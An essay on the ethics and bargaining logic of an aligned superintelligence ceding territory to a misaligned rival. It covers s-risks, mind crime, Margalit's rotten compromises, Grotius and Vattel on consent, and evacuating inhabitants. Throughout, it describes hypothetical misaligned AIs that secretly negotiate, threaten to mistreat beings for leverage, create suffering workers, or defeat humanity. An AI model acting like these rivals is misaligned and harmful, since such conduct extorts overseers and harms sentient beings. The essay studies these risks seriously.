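# Protecting sentient beings in territory ceded to a rival superintelligence

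## What ceding territory to a rival superintelligence would mean

A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than humans at nearly every task. If more than one existed, their goals might differ. One, the aligned superintelligence, might act on human values, including concern for other sentient beings, meaning anything able to have experiences that feel good or bad. Another, the rival, might give those beings no weight, or the wrong weight. If neither was sure of defeating the other, they might agree to divide resources or space to avoid a war. The ceded territory is the region this agreement would leave under the rival's control, which could be as small as a data centre or as large as a galaxy. Its inhabitants are all the sentient beings in it, including any the rival creates after the handover.

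All of this is hypothetical, since nobody has shown that a superintelligence exists. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July on an essay that treats the race to build one as something governments can still slow down. Published proposals for deals with misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its developers did not intend, concern much weaker systems. Very few authors have asked what would happen to the inhabitants of ceded territory. The closest material is a small body of work on large-scale future suffering, an essay on bargaining between value systems and two pieces of scenario fiction, which were mostly written for other purposes.

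### Why the two might divide territory

*AI 2027*, a fictional month-by-month forecast of AI development, contains a settlement of this kind in one of its two endings. DeepCent-2, a misaligned Chinese system, secretly offers a deal to Safer-4, its aligned American counterpart. DeepCent-2 wants to gather computing power and work on research problems forever. It regards the Chinese population as a nuisance and cares little about Earth. Because Safer-4 and its American partners are stronger, they take most of the resources in space and DeepCent-2 takes the rest. The terms given in the story cover shares of space and control of Earth, but none concerns sentient beings in DeepCent-2's share.

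The bargain is worse in *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, an early 2026 variation on the same story. Two misaligned systems put their chance of taking over the world at only 10%, and would probably lose an open conflict with the aligned system, Elara-3. Elara-3 nonetheless keeps only a quarter of space and cedes the rest to them, because a war would kill a great many people and because, like the humans it represents, it prefers a certain small share to the risk of losing everything.

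Simple arithmetic reproduces the reasoning, though fiction is not evidence of how real systems would behave. Suppose the two sides dispute 100 units of resources. Both put the aligned side's chance of winning a war at 60%, and the war would destroy 20 units, leaving 80 for the winner. By fighting, the aligned side expects 0.6 × 80 = 48 units and the rival expects 0.4 × 80 = 32. These amounts are the disagreement point, which is what each side can expect without a settlement. Peace would preserve all 100 units, so any split that gives the aligned side between 48 and 68 is better for both than war. If they share the saved 20 equally, the aligned side gets 58 and the rival 42.

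Overconfidence can make the bargain impossible. If each side put its own chance of winning at 65%, each would expect 52 units from war, and no division of 100 units could give both that much.

Caring about casualties also weakens the aligned side's bargaining position. If it counts the deaths in a war as a further loss worth 15 units, its expected value from fighting drops from 48 to 33, while the rival's stays at 32. An equal division of the gains from avoiding war then leaves the aligned side with 50.5 units and the rival with 49.5, which is 7.5 more than the rival would otherwise get. The rival could also increase this effect deliberately. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on how groups with different values might share out the galaxies, gives the example of someone indifferent to animals who threatens to mistreat them to extract resources from someone who cares.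 The essay also notes that little has been written publicly about threats, partly because spreading knowledge of them could make them more common.

Territory held by the rival may be worth less than nothing to the aligned side, rather than nothing, as assumed so far. If each unit the rival holds contains suffering that the aligned side counts as half a unit of loss, then, again leaving aside war deaths, the 58–42 split is worth 58 − 21 = 37 units to the aligned side. War is worth 48 − 16 = 32, since the rival would have a 40% chance of holding 80 units. Settling is still better, but by 5 units instead of 10. A term that kept all suffering out of the ceded territory would be worth up to 21 units to the aligned side, possibly far more than the rival would lose by complying.

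That gap is the economic case for a protection clause, a term that limits what the rival may do to inhabitants. Forethought argues more generally that if treating digital beings better requires little sacrifice from those who don't care about them, the minority who do care can compensate them for it. A separate difficulty is the commitment problem, which is that the rival might break its word once it could gain by doing so.

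The model is crude. Suffering need not grow in proportion to territory, and some people would reject the conversion into units altogether. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) surveys several moral views, including one on which no amount of happiness makes up for suffering at the level of torture. On that view, there may be no share of the universe large enough to make up for what happens in the rest.

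### Who the inhabitants would be

In both stories Earth stays with the aligned side, so the ceded territory initially contains no humans or wild animals. The situation would be different if a settlement gave up a continent or a data centre. Four groups of inhabitants need separate treatment because the same protection will not work for all of them.

Humans and animals present at the handover would be the easiest inhabitants to identify beforehand. They may be more likely to die than to suffer for long. The LessWrong post *P(s-risks to contemporary humans)* argues that misaligned AI is much more likely to cause extinction than prolonged suffering for people now alive, though it leaves the overall probability uncertain. A settlement that only forbade the rival to kill these inhabitants could make prolonged suffering more likely, because it would keep them alive while the rival remained indifferent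 to their welfare.

**Digital minds already running there.** A digital mind is one that runs on a computer, whether or not it copies a human brain. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, thought it possible that such minds already existed "to a very limited extent". An operator could copy them as fast as other software and erase one to make room for a newer version. Given enough hardware, they could think thousands or perhaps millions of times faster than people. At a thousandfold speed-up, a breach that took one calendar year to fix would last a thousand years for its victims.

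**The rival could later create new minds as workers or experimental subjects.** They would not exist at the handover, so nobody could count them or move them out beforehand. In the other ending of the fictional scenario *AI 2027*, misaligned AIs take over the whole Earth and breed human-like creatures to sit in office-like rooms and excitedly approve of everything. These creatures are to humans what corgis are to wolves. They may well be happy, but if so, it is because of a quirk in the AIs' drives, and a slightly different quirk could have made them miserable.

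**Minds that arise inside the rival's computations.** Nick Bostrom suggested the term mind crime for harm done to sentient beings that exist within an AI's own processing. Arbital's *Mindcrime*, an article in an online reference work on AI alignment, lists four ways it could happen:

- To predict people well, an AI may use models of them so detailed that the models are themselves people.
- Reasoning about alien civilisations could have the same result for aliens.
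- The most efficient design for some internal subsystem, even one that only allocates memory, might turn out to be a self-aware agent.
- An AI considering changes to itself could run and discard large numbers of conscious trial versions.

The number of such minds has no natural limit, because a system may consider many versions of each person it models. Not all of them would suffer. A self-aware subsystem with nothing like pleasure or pain might come into being and vanish, which is less serious, according to the article, but still worth avoiding.

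The line between created workers and mind crime is blurry, and authors draw it in different places. Sotala and Gloor discuss an AI's worker processes separately, as "suffering subroutines", while Arbital counts self-aware subsystems as mind crime. The distinction would matter to anyone watching from across the border, who could observe a robot in a mine but not a mind inside a calculation.

The later groups could be far larger than the earlier ones. Sotala and Gloor cite Bostrom's 2003 estimate that a single star might support 10<sup>25</sup> minds, more than a million billion times the number of people alive today. If only one in a billion of those minds were in agony, that would still be 10<sup>16</sup> minds, over a million times the present human population. The estimate describes what might be possible with mature technology, and nobody can test it. But even if it were too high by many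 orders of magnitude, the minds at one ceded star would still outnumber everyone on Earth.

"Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering" uses the term suffering risks, or s-risks, because numbers of this kind are possible. It defines an s-risk as one whose bad outcome would bring severe suffering on an astronomical scale, far beyond all that has existed on Earth so far. The suffering does not have to outweigh the happiness elsewhere. In an "astronomical suffering outcome", only a fraction of the population suffers terribly, but the population is so large that this suffering exceeds all the suffering in Earth's history. Ceded territory fits this description well, because suffering there could reach that scale even if the aligned superintelligence filled its own share with good lives.

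### How suffering could arise without malice

In the scenario closest to an ungoverned territory in Sotala and Gloor's paper, the makers of the first superintelligence tell it to give every living human a planet or a galaxy, with no rules about what happens inside. Sotala and Gloor expect that some owners would use theirs for cruelty on a large scale. The more unsettling claim in this literature is that a rival superintelligence could cause great suffering without any taste for cruelty.

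*Suffering-focused AI safety* (Gloor, 2016) describes how a superintelligence could create suffering while pursuing a goal that has nothing to do with sentient beings, such as DeepCent-2's endless research. More resources help with almost any goal, so the system expands into space. To use what it finds there, it must build factories, supercomputers and workers of some sort, which may look nothing like human workers. Only some of the possible designs for these workers can suffer. Evolution has produced many minds that feel, which Gloor takes as weak evidence that some of the easiest designs can suffer. Pain also steers behaviour, and it might be the simplest way to make a worker do what its maker requires. A designer who cared about suffering would give up some efficiency to avoid it, but the rival would choose a design that suffers if it were even slightly more efficient, and would then make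 many copies.

The step about efficiency is doubtful, because Gloor admits that nobody knows whether such workers would perform best if they sometimes suffered. It is equally unclear what suffering requires. If quite simple algorithms can suffer, an indifferent system would produce huge numbers of sufferers by accident, but there would be fewer if suffering depends on a particular kind of self-model, as one theory holds. Sotala and Gloor give a reason to fear that negative feelings would outweigh positive ones. One psychological hypothesis holds that negative emotions trigger specific responses, such as flight from danger, while positive ones encourage play and help an individual build skills and friendships. A rival that supplied its workers with everything they needed, and did not want them to act independently, might have a use for fear but not for joy, though this extrapolates a very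 long way from an idea about human emotion.

The rival might also cause suffering in simulations that it runs only to gain information. To understand human psychology, perhaps so that it could predict the people across the border, it might put detailed simulated humans through one situation after another and then delete them. It might also simulate the evolution of life to estimate how common aliens are and what they value. If that simulation were detailed enough, each run would repeat the hunger, disease and predation that wild animals experience.

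A rival superintelligence could also harm the humans and animals left in ceded territory through neglect, without building anything for that purpose. They would depend on air, water, farmland and a tolerable climate, and a rival that wanted the land for machinery could ruin all of these without considering who lived there. Human history has milder parallels. For example, Sotala and Gloor cite figures of 795 million people going hungry while a third of all food went to waste.

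A rival with the wrong values could cause suffering, just as one with no values could. Sotala and Gloor describe a superintelligence that aims to maximise happiness and takes literally another of Bostrom's estimates, that each second of delay in colonising space loses 10<sup>14</sup> potential lives. Although it treats suffering as bad, it might still send out colonising machines that suffer, because designing painless ones would take time.

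In Gloor's cases of uncontrolled AI, hardly any of the suffering comes from the AI's final goal. It comes from what the AI builds to reach that goal. By his reasoning, a "paperclip maximiser", which wants as many paperclips as possible, would be reluctant to use resources on simulations and side projects because it could turn all matter into paperclips. An AI that only wants to protect a single paperclip has almost achieved its goal, so it could use a galaxy's worth of resources for precautions and research. Gloor also notes that AIs with such easily met goals may be easier to compromise with. If both points hold, the rival most willing to settle could also have the most resources left for harmful computation, and the aligned side should not take modest demands as a sign of safety.

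### Whether a stronger rival would cause less suffering

People have kept animals in terrible conditions mainly because it is the cheapest way to get meat, and might stop once a cheaper way exists. *Less capable misaligned ASIs imply more suffering*, a LessWrong post from March 2026, applies this idea to artificial superintelligence (ASI). It claims that if a misaligned ASI is going to defeat humanity, the weaker it is when it turns on its makers, the more suffering there will probably be.

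Part of the argument concerns the war. A very strong system might win in hours or days, while a weaker one would fight a long campaign by crude means. The larger part concerns the aftermath. Humans farm animals because they cannot yet make the same products from scratch at the same cost, and they breed dogs into painful shapes because they can't get what they want from a dog any other way. A weak ASI might likewise keep humans for labour, to help it model human behaviour, or to satisfy a distorted preference, acquired in training, about human-like beings. A strong one could build substitutes. Suffering would therefore be worst at an intermediate level of capability, where an AI can overpower humanity but still needs it. The post concludes that delaying an alignment failure has some value even if the failure is inevitable.

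This applies only partly to a settlement, because the post assumes that the AI wins, whereas a settlement happens because the rival can't count on winning. The long, crude war is then the disagreement point, meaning what would happen if the two sides failed to agree, and it gives the aligned side one more reason to avoid fighting. The point about dependence on living creatures applies better, but a stalemate shows only the two sides' relative strength, and both might have stopped needing humans long before. If the rival did still need them, the humans and animals in its territory would probably be in most danger in the early years, while it had a use for them.

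The post raises the objection that a weak AI's failed revolt could serve as a warning and prevent later disasters, but does not estimate how likely that is. A reader objected that the argument fails for an AI that wants humans to suffer. The reply was that a weak AI of that kind would grow strong anyway, so its initial strength would hardly matter.

The post also concedes, in a single line at the end, that the beings a strong AI engineers in place of humans might be sentient too, and this concession is more damaging to its argument. Gloor's workers and simulated creatures are examples of such beings, and a more capable rival could make more of them. The post's analogy with farming, which it offers without any estimates, gives some reason to think that humans and animals already in the territory would suffer less under a stronger rival. But a stronger rival could just as easily cause more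 suffering among the minds it makes itself.

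## Whether a settlement may leave anyone under the rival's control

A settlement that leaves both parties better off than war can still be wrong, because it may harm others. The inhabitants of ceded territory would have no part in the negotiation, and most of them would not yet exist. The relevant arguments come from writing about human states, chiefly early modern books on the law of nations and recent philosophy about slavery and the Second World War. Some of these arguments support refusing any settlement that leaves anyone under the rival's control, while others would allow one if the people in the territory agreed or if war would be worse.

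### Refusing any deal that sustains cruelty

The case for refusal comes from the philosopher Avishai Margalit (2005), in *I. Indecent Compromise II. Decent Peace*. He approves of most political compromises, including many that give up some justice for peace, but rejects any "rotten compromise", an agreement that establishes or maintains a political order with systematic cruelty and humiliation as permanent features. He defines cruelty as a pattern of behaviour that wilfully causes pain and distress, and humiliation as treating humans as nonhumans. The people who suffer are usually not a party to the agreement. In *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises*, a talk about his book of that name, Margalit (2009) said that one must avoid such agreements "come what may".

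His reason is that morality concerns how humans should treat one another simply as humans. A regime that treats some of them as nonhuman attacks that foundation, so he does not weigh its cruelty against other goods in the usual way. The position also fits the common intuition that people have no right to secure their own safety by ceding territory where others will be permanently tormented.

An agreement can also be rotten because of who signs it. At Munich in September 1938, Britain and France let Germany take the Sudetenland, a German-speaking border strip of Czechoslovakia, in return for a promise of no further demands. Germany seized the rest of the country six months later. Margalit thinks the terms alone were defensible, since a democratic German government could have asked for the same land in the name of self-determination. He considers the deal rotten because Hitler's regime rejected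 the idea of a shared humanity, a rejection he calls radical evil.

Neither test was designed for a rival superintelligence. A system that builds workers capable of pain because they are slightly more efficient is not wilfully cruel in the ordinary sense, though it might be if it knew they were suffering and carried on. Margalit's concept of humiliation applies only to humans, so it excludes animals and many digital minds. Extending his ban to all inhabitants would require basing it on sentience instead of shared humanity, and counting pain that the rival foresees as well as pain it intends. That is a large change, because his argument for the ban depends on membership of the human species.

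It is also unclear whether indifference amounts to radical evil. A 2010 review of Margalit's book in The New York Review of Books disputes his view that Nazism was radically evil and Soviet communism was not. The reviewer argues that Lenin denied moral standing to whole groups, such as priests and richer peasants, because he thought they were historically obsolete, and that this repudiated morality too. By that reasoning, a rival that gave humans no weight would be radically evil even if it hated no one. A reviewer in Commonweal, an American Catholic magazine, asks whether killing innocent people because they supposedly don't count is much worse than killing them because they stand in the way of a revolution. An indifferent rival might kill people both because it thinks they don't count and because they are in its way.

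**Yalta.** Margalit's most useful example for a division of territory is the agreement that Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin reached at Yalta in February 1945. It left Eastern Europe under Soviet domination and led to the forced return of Soviet citizens who had ended up under western control during the war. According to The New York Review of Books, American and British forces sent back over two million people between May 1945 and 1947. Some had collaborated with the Nazis, but most were Soviet soldiers whom the Germans had captured, and some had never been Soviet citizens. Soviet authorities executed many of those who returned.

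The British foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, argued that the returns were necessary to get back around 25,000 British and American prisoners held by the Soviets and to keep good relations with Moscow. Margalit replies that there is no evidence that the Soviets threatened to keep these prisoners or that a refusal would have ended the alliance. He concludes that the Allies acted out of convenience rather than necessity. He concedes that they could do very little about Eastern Europe, since the Soviet army was already there, but he still condemns the agreement for making Stalin's rule legitimate.

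In *Compromise*, the theologian Nigel Biggar disputes the verdict on the western Allies' return of Soviet citizens to Stalin. He argues that the Allies had only a secondary responsibility for these people, and that most of the blame for what happened to them belongs to Stalin. In his view, the Allies may have strongly suspected how Stalin would treat the returnees but could not have known, and they had good reason to protect an alliance that was still fighting Germany. Biggar adds that the returnees had fought for the Nazis and so arguably deserved some punishment as traitors. This last argument is weak if the other account is right that most of them were simply former prisoners of war.

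Leaving the rival in possession of territory nobody can take from it resembles the Allied position in Eastern Europe, but handing over people who are already in safe territory resembles the forced returns and would be much harder to defend. The same objection would apply to a term requiring the aligned side to send back anyone who escaped. The American Constitution contained such a term for people who escaped slavery, and Margalit singles it out as particularly hideous.

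The Commonweal review finds the word "maintain" in Margalit's ban ambiguous. Merely negotiating with a cruel regime can help maintain it by giving it legitimacy, so the ban could cover every agreement with such a regime. Margalit can't want that, because he thinks Churchill was right to ally with Stalin against Hitler. The review suggests that the rule may be to avoid agreements with inhuman regimes unless those agreements help fight even worse regimes.

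Margalit had largely accepted this by 2005. Near the end of his first lecture, he called "come what may" an overstatement and said one should accept a rotten compromise if and only if it prevents much worse cruelty and humiliation. When an audience member asked in 2009 about regimes with nuclear weapons, he said a deal might be acceptable if the other side was using coercion, meaning a threat that makes all of one's options much worse than they were. He had no general rule for such cases and thought they depended on the facts.

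The exception is narrow because only preventing worse cruelty can justify a rotten compromise. In the story about Elara-3, the aligned system cedes three quarters of space partly to avoid deaths in a war. On Margalit's terms, avoiding those deaths would not justify ceding the space, but the settlement could be justified if the rival might otherwise win and treat everyone as badly as it treats the inhabitants of its own share.

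Margalit also limits how long anyone may wait for relief. The framers of the American Constitution kept the import of enslaved people legal until 1808, about twenty years after writing it. James Madison complained that twenty years of imports would do all the harm anyone could fear, but defended the clause because the older arrangement had allowed the trade forever. Margalit thinks improving on the older arrangement is not enough. He rejects compromises that create a "desert generation", his term for people like the Israelites who died in the wilderness before their children reached the Promised Land. In his view, a compromise that accepts cruelty now must offer a prospect of ending it within a living generation, unless it is the only way to prevent something much worse.

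This test becomes very strict for digital minds. If they ran a thousand times faster than human minds, a 25-year generation would pass in about nine days, so a protection clause that took even a month to come into force would usually fail the test.

### Asking those who would be ceded

Another view is that the inhabitants should decide. Grotius, in *On the Public Faith, by Which War is Concluded*, a chapter of his 1625 treatise on the law of war, describes a kingdom as a trust that a ruler holds for the people and cannot give away at will. To cede part of it, the ruler needs the consent of both the whole people and the inhabitants of that part. Otherwise, Grotius writes, the transfer is like tearing a limb from a body. He allows a whole people to place itself under another ruler in extreme necessity, but this exception does not cover a majority giving up a minority.

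This rule prevents the most obvious abuse, in which people who would remain outside the rival's control vote to hand others over in exchange for peace. But it also lets a single province force everyone else into a war they might lose.

The Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel makes more allowance for necessity in *Of Nations Considered in Themselves*, the first book of his 1758 treatise. He agrees that a nation may not trade away its members' liberty for some advantage, since they did not join it to be at its disposal "like a farm or a herd of cattle". But it may abandon them in extreme necessity, or when public safety requires it, and the transfer then binds the nation that made it. He does not require the consent of the people abandoned.

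But Vattel denies that they owe the new ruler obedience. Once their nation has cut them off, they recover their original rights and may resist if they can. His example is Burgundy, which Francis I of France promised to the emperor Charles V in the Treaty of Madrid. The Burgundians declared that they would take up arms before accepting a new master. Vattel admits that such people can seldom resist and usually do best to submit and seek good terms. Against a superintelligence, the right to resist would be almost useless without outside help.

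He also lets a ruler with absolute authority judge whether necessity exists. An aligned superintelligence that made this judgement alone would be in the same position. It might be mistaken, or might call a settlement necessary because the alternative would harm the people it represents. France had a check that such a superintelligence would lack. When Francis came home, the leading men of the kingdom met at Cognac and resolved that he had no authority to break up the kingdom, and the French declared the treaty void.

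Grotius offers a further condition that could apply when consent is missing. He holds that a state may give up its subjects' private property to make peace, but it owes them compensation. If it can't pay at the time, it must pay once it can. He says this about property, not people, but the principle extends naturally to them. If the aligned side gained most of a galaxy by abandoning some inhabitants, it would owe them help once it could provide it.

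Most inhabitants could not consent. In the chapter *On secondary acquisition of property by the act of man* (2013 edition), Grotius requires an outward sign of a rational will before an owner can transfer property. An animal can show that it dislikes a place, but it can't agree to a change of ruler. Adult humans could vote, but they would do so under the threat of war. Even a free vote might not justify unlimited power, because people who surrender every right have none left to enforce the new ruler's promises.

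Even if some digital minds could reason and speak as well as any human voter, their consent would be easy to fake. A mind's operator could alter its preferences before asking for its consent, or make a million copies of a mind that would agree. The human-like creatures at the end of *AI 2027* approve of everything because the AIs bred them to, so their approval is no evidence that they are treated properly.

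Minds that do not yet exist can't be asked for consent. The nearest substitute is a guardian who would decide on their behalf, like those courts appoint for young children. The guardian would have to judge whether the inhabitants would be better off under the settlement or after a war. This turns consent into a comparison of outcomes, but only outcomes for the inhabitants would count. The guardian could not accept a worse life for them because peace was good for everyone else.

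Margalit draws a similar distinction between choosing a sacrifice and imposing it. Immigrants may decide to work hard all their lives so that their children will live better, and that choice can give their work meaning, but nobody else may make it for them.

### Accepting whatever is better than war

The case for ceding territory is simplest when refusing would be worse for the victims themselves. Suppose 100 units of territory are in dispute, and that a war carries a 40% chance of losing all of them, while a settlement would cede 30. Suppose also that each unit under the rival contains the same amount of suffering, and that units under the aligned side contain none. The expected amount of suffering is then 40 units' worth under war and 30 under the settlement.

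| Choice | Calculation | Expected units of suffering |
|---|---|---|
| Fight | 0.4 × 100 | 40 |
| Settle without a protection clause | 1 × 30 | 30 |
| Settle with a clause that prevents 90% of the suffering | 30 × 0.1 | 3 |
| Settle with the same clause, if the rival has a 50% chance of ignoring it | 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 30 | 16.5 |

Settling without a protective clause reduces expected suffering by a quarter, because the ceded share is smaller than the chance of losing. A clause that works reduces the remaining suffering by 90%. In general, if *p* is the chance of losing everything, *c* is the share ceded and *r* is the fraction of suffering that the clause prevents, settling reduces expected suffering when *c*(1 − *r*) < *p*.

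The formula can also give absurd results. If a clause prevents 90% of suffering, the formula implies that ceding all 100 units would produce only 10 units of suffering, compared with 40 from war. But once the aligned side had given up everything, it would have no way to enforce the clause. *r* therefore depends on *c*, and will probably fall as the ceded share grows.

A more basic problem is that a rival that simply wants as much territory as possible would refuse 30 units, because a 40% chance of winning all 100 gives it an expected 40 from war. If fighting destroyed 25 units, the rival would expect 0.4 × 75 = 30 and might accept 30. But the suffering expected from war would then also be 30, because there would be less territory for the rival to fill. Under these assumptions, the smallest share the rival will accept always equals the territory it can expect to hold after fighting, so dividing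 the territory can't reduce expected suffering by itself.

The example can still work if the rival prefers a guaranteed 30 units to a gamble on 100, perhaps because its goals are modest. It can also work if the rival has something else to lose, such as its own existence, or if the two sides estimate the odds differently. Otherwise, the whole reduction in expected suffering has to come from the protection clause. Peace can easily increase expected suffering instead, as it does in the 58–42 split worked out earlier, where the rival gets more territory from peace than it could expect from war.

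The table's largest omission is the harm of the war itself. A long war between superintelligences could kill or injure enormous numbers of beings on both sides, and weapons might ruin places that neither side was trying to capture. Each side might also create suffering minds to do its fighting or planning. If the war caused 20 units of suffering, the figure for fighting would rise from 40 to 60, and the aligned side could accept a much worse settlement before war became preferable. The table also leaves out the good lives that victory would protect, which matters to anyone who thinks happiness can outweigh some suffering.

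Suffering per unit might not be equal either. A rival with a hostile neighbour might run detailed simulations of humans to predict that neighbour's actions for as long as the border lasted. It could also mistreat inhabitants to extract concessions. A rival that had won outright would have neither motive. If a unit of ceded territory held more than a third more suffering than a unit under a victorious rival, the 30 units would be worse than the expected 40. But a rival that had conquered everything would also control the humans on the aligned side, and no one could ever help them.

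Fighting gives a 60% chance that nobody ends up under the rival's control, while settling makes it certain that some will. Someone who thinks it especially wrong to abandon people knowingly might prefer to fight, even if fighting has higher expected suffering. Someone who mainly fears the worst possible outcome would prefer to settle, because that removes the immediate 40% risk of losing everything.

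The comparison should also include the people who live in the territory. Western audiences ask Ukrainians why their country does not give up land, since lives are worth more. Olena Komar (2024), writing in a Ukrainian philosophy journal, recommends Margalit's book to Ukrainians who face this question, and calls the claim that nothing is dearer than human life moral sophistry in this setting. Weighing lives against land leaves out the lives of people who would remain on that land under occupation.

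A rule of accepting whatever is better than war also rewards threats to mistreat inhabitants. Churchill compared Munich to a robber who demands one pound at gunpoint, then two, and finally settles for one pound, seventeen shillings and sixpence, with the rest in promises of good will. Paying may look better than being shot each time, but a robber who knows the victim will pay has reason to demand more. When deciding whether to accept a settlement, the aligned side could ignore harms that the rival threatens only to get better terms, while still counting harms it would cause anyway. This would deter threats only if the rival believed the aligned side would do it, and the two kinds of harm could be hard to tell apart.

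Even without threats, being better than war is a low standard. Margalit points out that if one agreement is better than a bloody conflict, others will be too. So if the rival would have accepted a settlement that protected inhabitants, being better than war does not justify one that leaves them unprotected. Margalit criticizes the forced return of Soviet citizens after Yalta for the same reason. He thinks the Allies could have let them choose whether to go home and still kept the alliance.

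### Whether control is wrong even without suffering

The philosopher Philip Pettit would see a wrong in leaving inhabitants under the rival's control even if a protection clause worked perfectly and they all lived comfortably. In *Republicanism* (1997) he argues that one person dominates another by having the power to interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, even if they never use it. A slave with a kind master is still unfree because the master could change his mind. Inhabitants who lived well only because the rival chose to treat them well would be unfree for the same reason.

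Pettit's account gives the aligned side a reason to care about the rival's power as well as its behaviour. On this account, it matters what would happen if the rival's plans changed, even if a good record under a weak clause might reassure someone who measures only suffering. If another power could reliably stop the rival from breaking the clause, the domination would be reduced but would not disappear, because the inhabitants would then depend on their protector's willingness to act. They would be freer still if they could leave or bring complaints themselves.

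The main objection is that the same account implies that much of what the aligned side might do is also wrong. People ruled by a benevolent superintelligence they can't control are dominated too. If domination alone made a settlement impermissible, refusing to cede territory would still leave everyone dominated, though by a kinder ruler. A defender of Pettit could answer that humans must also keep effective control over the aligned superintelligence, and that this is a reasonable demand. If humans have that control, moving people to the rival's territory takes away a freedom they had, but otherwise the move makes them less safe without making them much less free.

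Most people would rather live under a kind but unaccountable ruler than die in a war, and almost anyone would rather live under one than be tortured. Domination is therefore better understood as a serious drawback of a settlement than as a reason to refuse every settlement.

It is doubtful that this harm applies to animals. On a broad reading of domination, an animal is dominated because it makes choices, such as where to sleep or whom to approach, that a keeper can override at any time. But Pettit's later work connects freedom with the ability to take part in reasoned discussion. A narrower reading based on that ability would exclude animals, since they can't contest a decision or hold their ruler to account. Humans also already have almost unlimited power over other animals, so a settlement would only transfer that power to the rival. The case for protecting animals in ceded territory is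 stronger if it rests on their suffering rather than their freedom.

Digital minds capable of reasoning would fall within either reading, and their position would be worse than a human slave's. A slave owner can threaten or punish, but a rival that runs a mind on its own hardware could erase that mind's desire to object, so a lack of complaints would not show that the rival's power was harmless. The most extreme case is a person whom the rival simulates in detail within its own calculations, since that person exists only as long as the rival chooses to continue the simulation.

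### Complicity and victims who do not yet exist

The aligned side might reply that it is not doing the harm, only failing to prevent harm done by the rival. Biggar's account of complicity is relevant to that defence. He distinguishes willing collusion in cruelty from reluctant help with something that may turn out cruel. He regards willing collusion as a culpable injustice, not a compromise. Reluctant help can be justified if it serves an important enough good and goes no further than necessary, and if the consequences of refusing would be too severe. He also holds that someone powerless to stop a cruelty does no wrong by passively accepting it.

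In the worked example, the aligned side has a 60% chance of winning a war but chooses not to fight, in return for a secure 70 units. Peace may also help the rival, which could then use resources for its own projects that it would have used for defence. The aligned side would therefore be giving reluctant help, and would have to show that the losses from war would have been too great and that it had conceded no more than it needed to. Handing over territory it already held would be more active help than recognising the rival's hold on territory it had never controlled, and supplying hardware or designs for the rival's new minds would be more active still.

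Biggar excuses the Allies partly because they did not know what Stalin would do to the returnees. A superintelligence would probably predict its rival's plans better than Roosevelt or Churchill could predict Stalin's, so it would have a weaker excuse. It might still be unsure whether the rival's workers could suffer, since that depends on unsolved questions about consciousness. This doubt would reduce its responsibility only if it had seriously tried to find out.

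Biggar thinks that a justified compromise should bring regret but not guilt, and he distinguishes putting a cause aside for good reasons from abandoning it. His example is the Peace of Vereeniging, which ended the Second Boer War in 1902. Britain had claimed to defend the rights of black Africans, yet it agreed to let the defeated Boer republics decide on those rights once they regained self-government. Biggar defends the decision because insisting on the rights could have restarted the war, and because the British hoped to secure them later by political means. Black South Africans did not gain an equal national vote until 1994. The British may have been sincere, but their hope did not help people who lived and died in the meantime. A settlement that relied on the rival becoming kinder would carry the same risk.

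Most victims of a settlement would be minds that the rival creates after the handover. There is a serious argument that this makes the settlement less wrong in some cases. The philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that some choices determine who will exist, so the people who result can't say that a different choice would have been better for them. If the rival creates a worker whose life is poor but still worth living, another settlement would not have given that worker a better life, because the worker would probably never have existed.

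The argument fails where protection matters most, in the case of lives that consist mainly of agony. Such a life is bad for whoever lives it, and the fact that the victim would otherwise not have existed does not excuse creating it. Parfit himself thought that choices that affect who comes to exist could be wrong even when they leave no particular person worse off.

Biggar's point that people are not primarily responsible for the effects of others' choices gives the aligned side a better defence, because the rival would decide freely whether to create these minds. But the aligned side would know when it signed that the settlement would help determine how many the rival could create. Margalit's objection to the desert generation is that people alive now should not be made to suffer so that later people can flourish. It is hard to see why making later people suffer for the peace of those alive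 now would be any better.

Victims who do not yet exist are in one respect easier to protect than people already in the territory, who must be moved or kept safe for as long as they live there. Neither step is necessary for minds that the rival has not yet made if the settlement prevents it from making them.

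## Moving the inhabitants out before the handover

If the inhabitants leave before the rival takes over, nobody has to trust the rival to treat them well. A promise not to harm them protects them only while the rival keeps it or someone enforces it. Once they reach the aligned side's territory, they are as safe as that territory is. The aligned side would also have to refuse to send anyone back, which the Allies failed to do after Yalta.

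The easiest way to keep inhabitants out of ceded territory is to draw the border around inhabited places, which is roughly what happens in both of the fictional settlements, where Earth stays with the aligned side. Moving inhabitants out matters when the rival insists on an inhabited place or already holds one. It is much harder when the rival already holds the place, because the rival must let the inhabitants go and may have had years to harm them first.

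### Humans and animals

Some people would refuse to leave. Soviet authorities evacuated about 116,000 people from around Chernobyl in 1986, and roughly 1,200, most of them elderly, later moved back to their villages without permission. They more or less understood the risk they were taking, but an adult who stayed under a rival superintelligence would be taking a much less familiar one, might have no later chance to leave, and might also be taking that risk on behalf of children not yet born.

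On the usual liberal view, competent adults may take such risks with their own lives. But the rival could also use anyone who stays as a hostage, threatening to mistreat them whenever it wanted a concession. The aligned side therefore has a reason to compel people to leave even if it knows their interests no better than they do. Whether that reason is sufficient depends on how many people would refuse to leave and how likely such threats are. The case for compulsion is clearer for children. In March 2023 Ukraine adopted rules for the compulsory evacuation of children from areas of active fighting, so a parent's decision to stay no longer determines whether the child stays.

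Domestic animals can travel with people, and evacuations go better when they do. Some residents stayed behind after Hurricane Katrina because rescuers would not take their pets, and in 2006 the US Congress passed a law requiring evacuation plans to include pets. There are far more farm animals, and moving them would achieve little if their lives were still bad afterward.

Evacuations attempted so far have not been able to reach most wild animals. When the Kariba Dam flooded more than 5,000 square kilometres of the Zambezi valley from 1958, Operation Noah rescued over 6,000 animals, or about one per square kilometre, and nobody tried to save the insects. A superintelligence could do far better, but the animals would still need somewhere to live, and other habitats already have animals living in them.

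One alternative is to stop the animals from breeding some time before the handover, so that few remain when the rival arrives. Many conservationists would find this appalling. Some writers on wild-animal suffering, such as Brian Tomasik, think most wild animals suffer more than they enjoy life, and on that view an empty habitat may be no loss.

### Digital minds and the copies left behind

Digital minds seem the easiest inhabitants to move, since they can travel as data. Bostrom and Shulman suggest in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023) that moving a mind from one computer to another can count as survival, and need not be objectionable if the mind consents.

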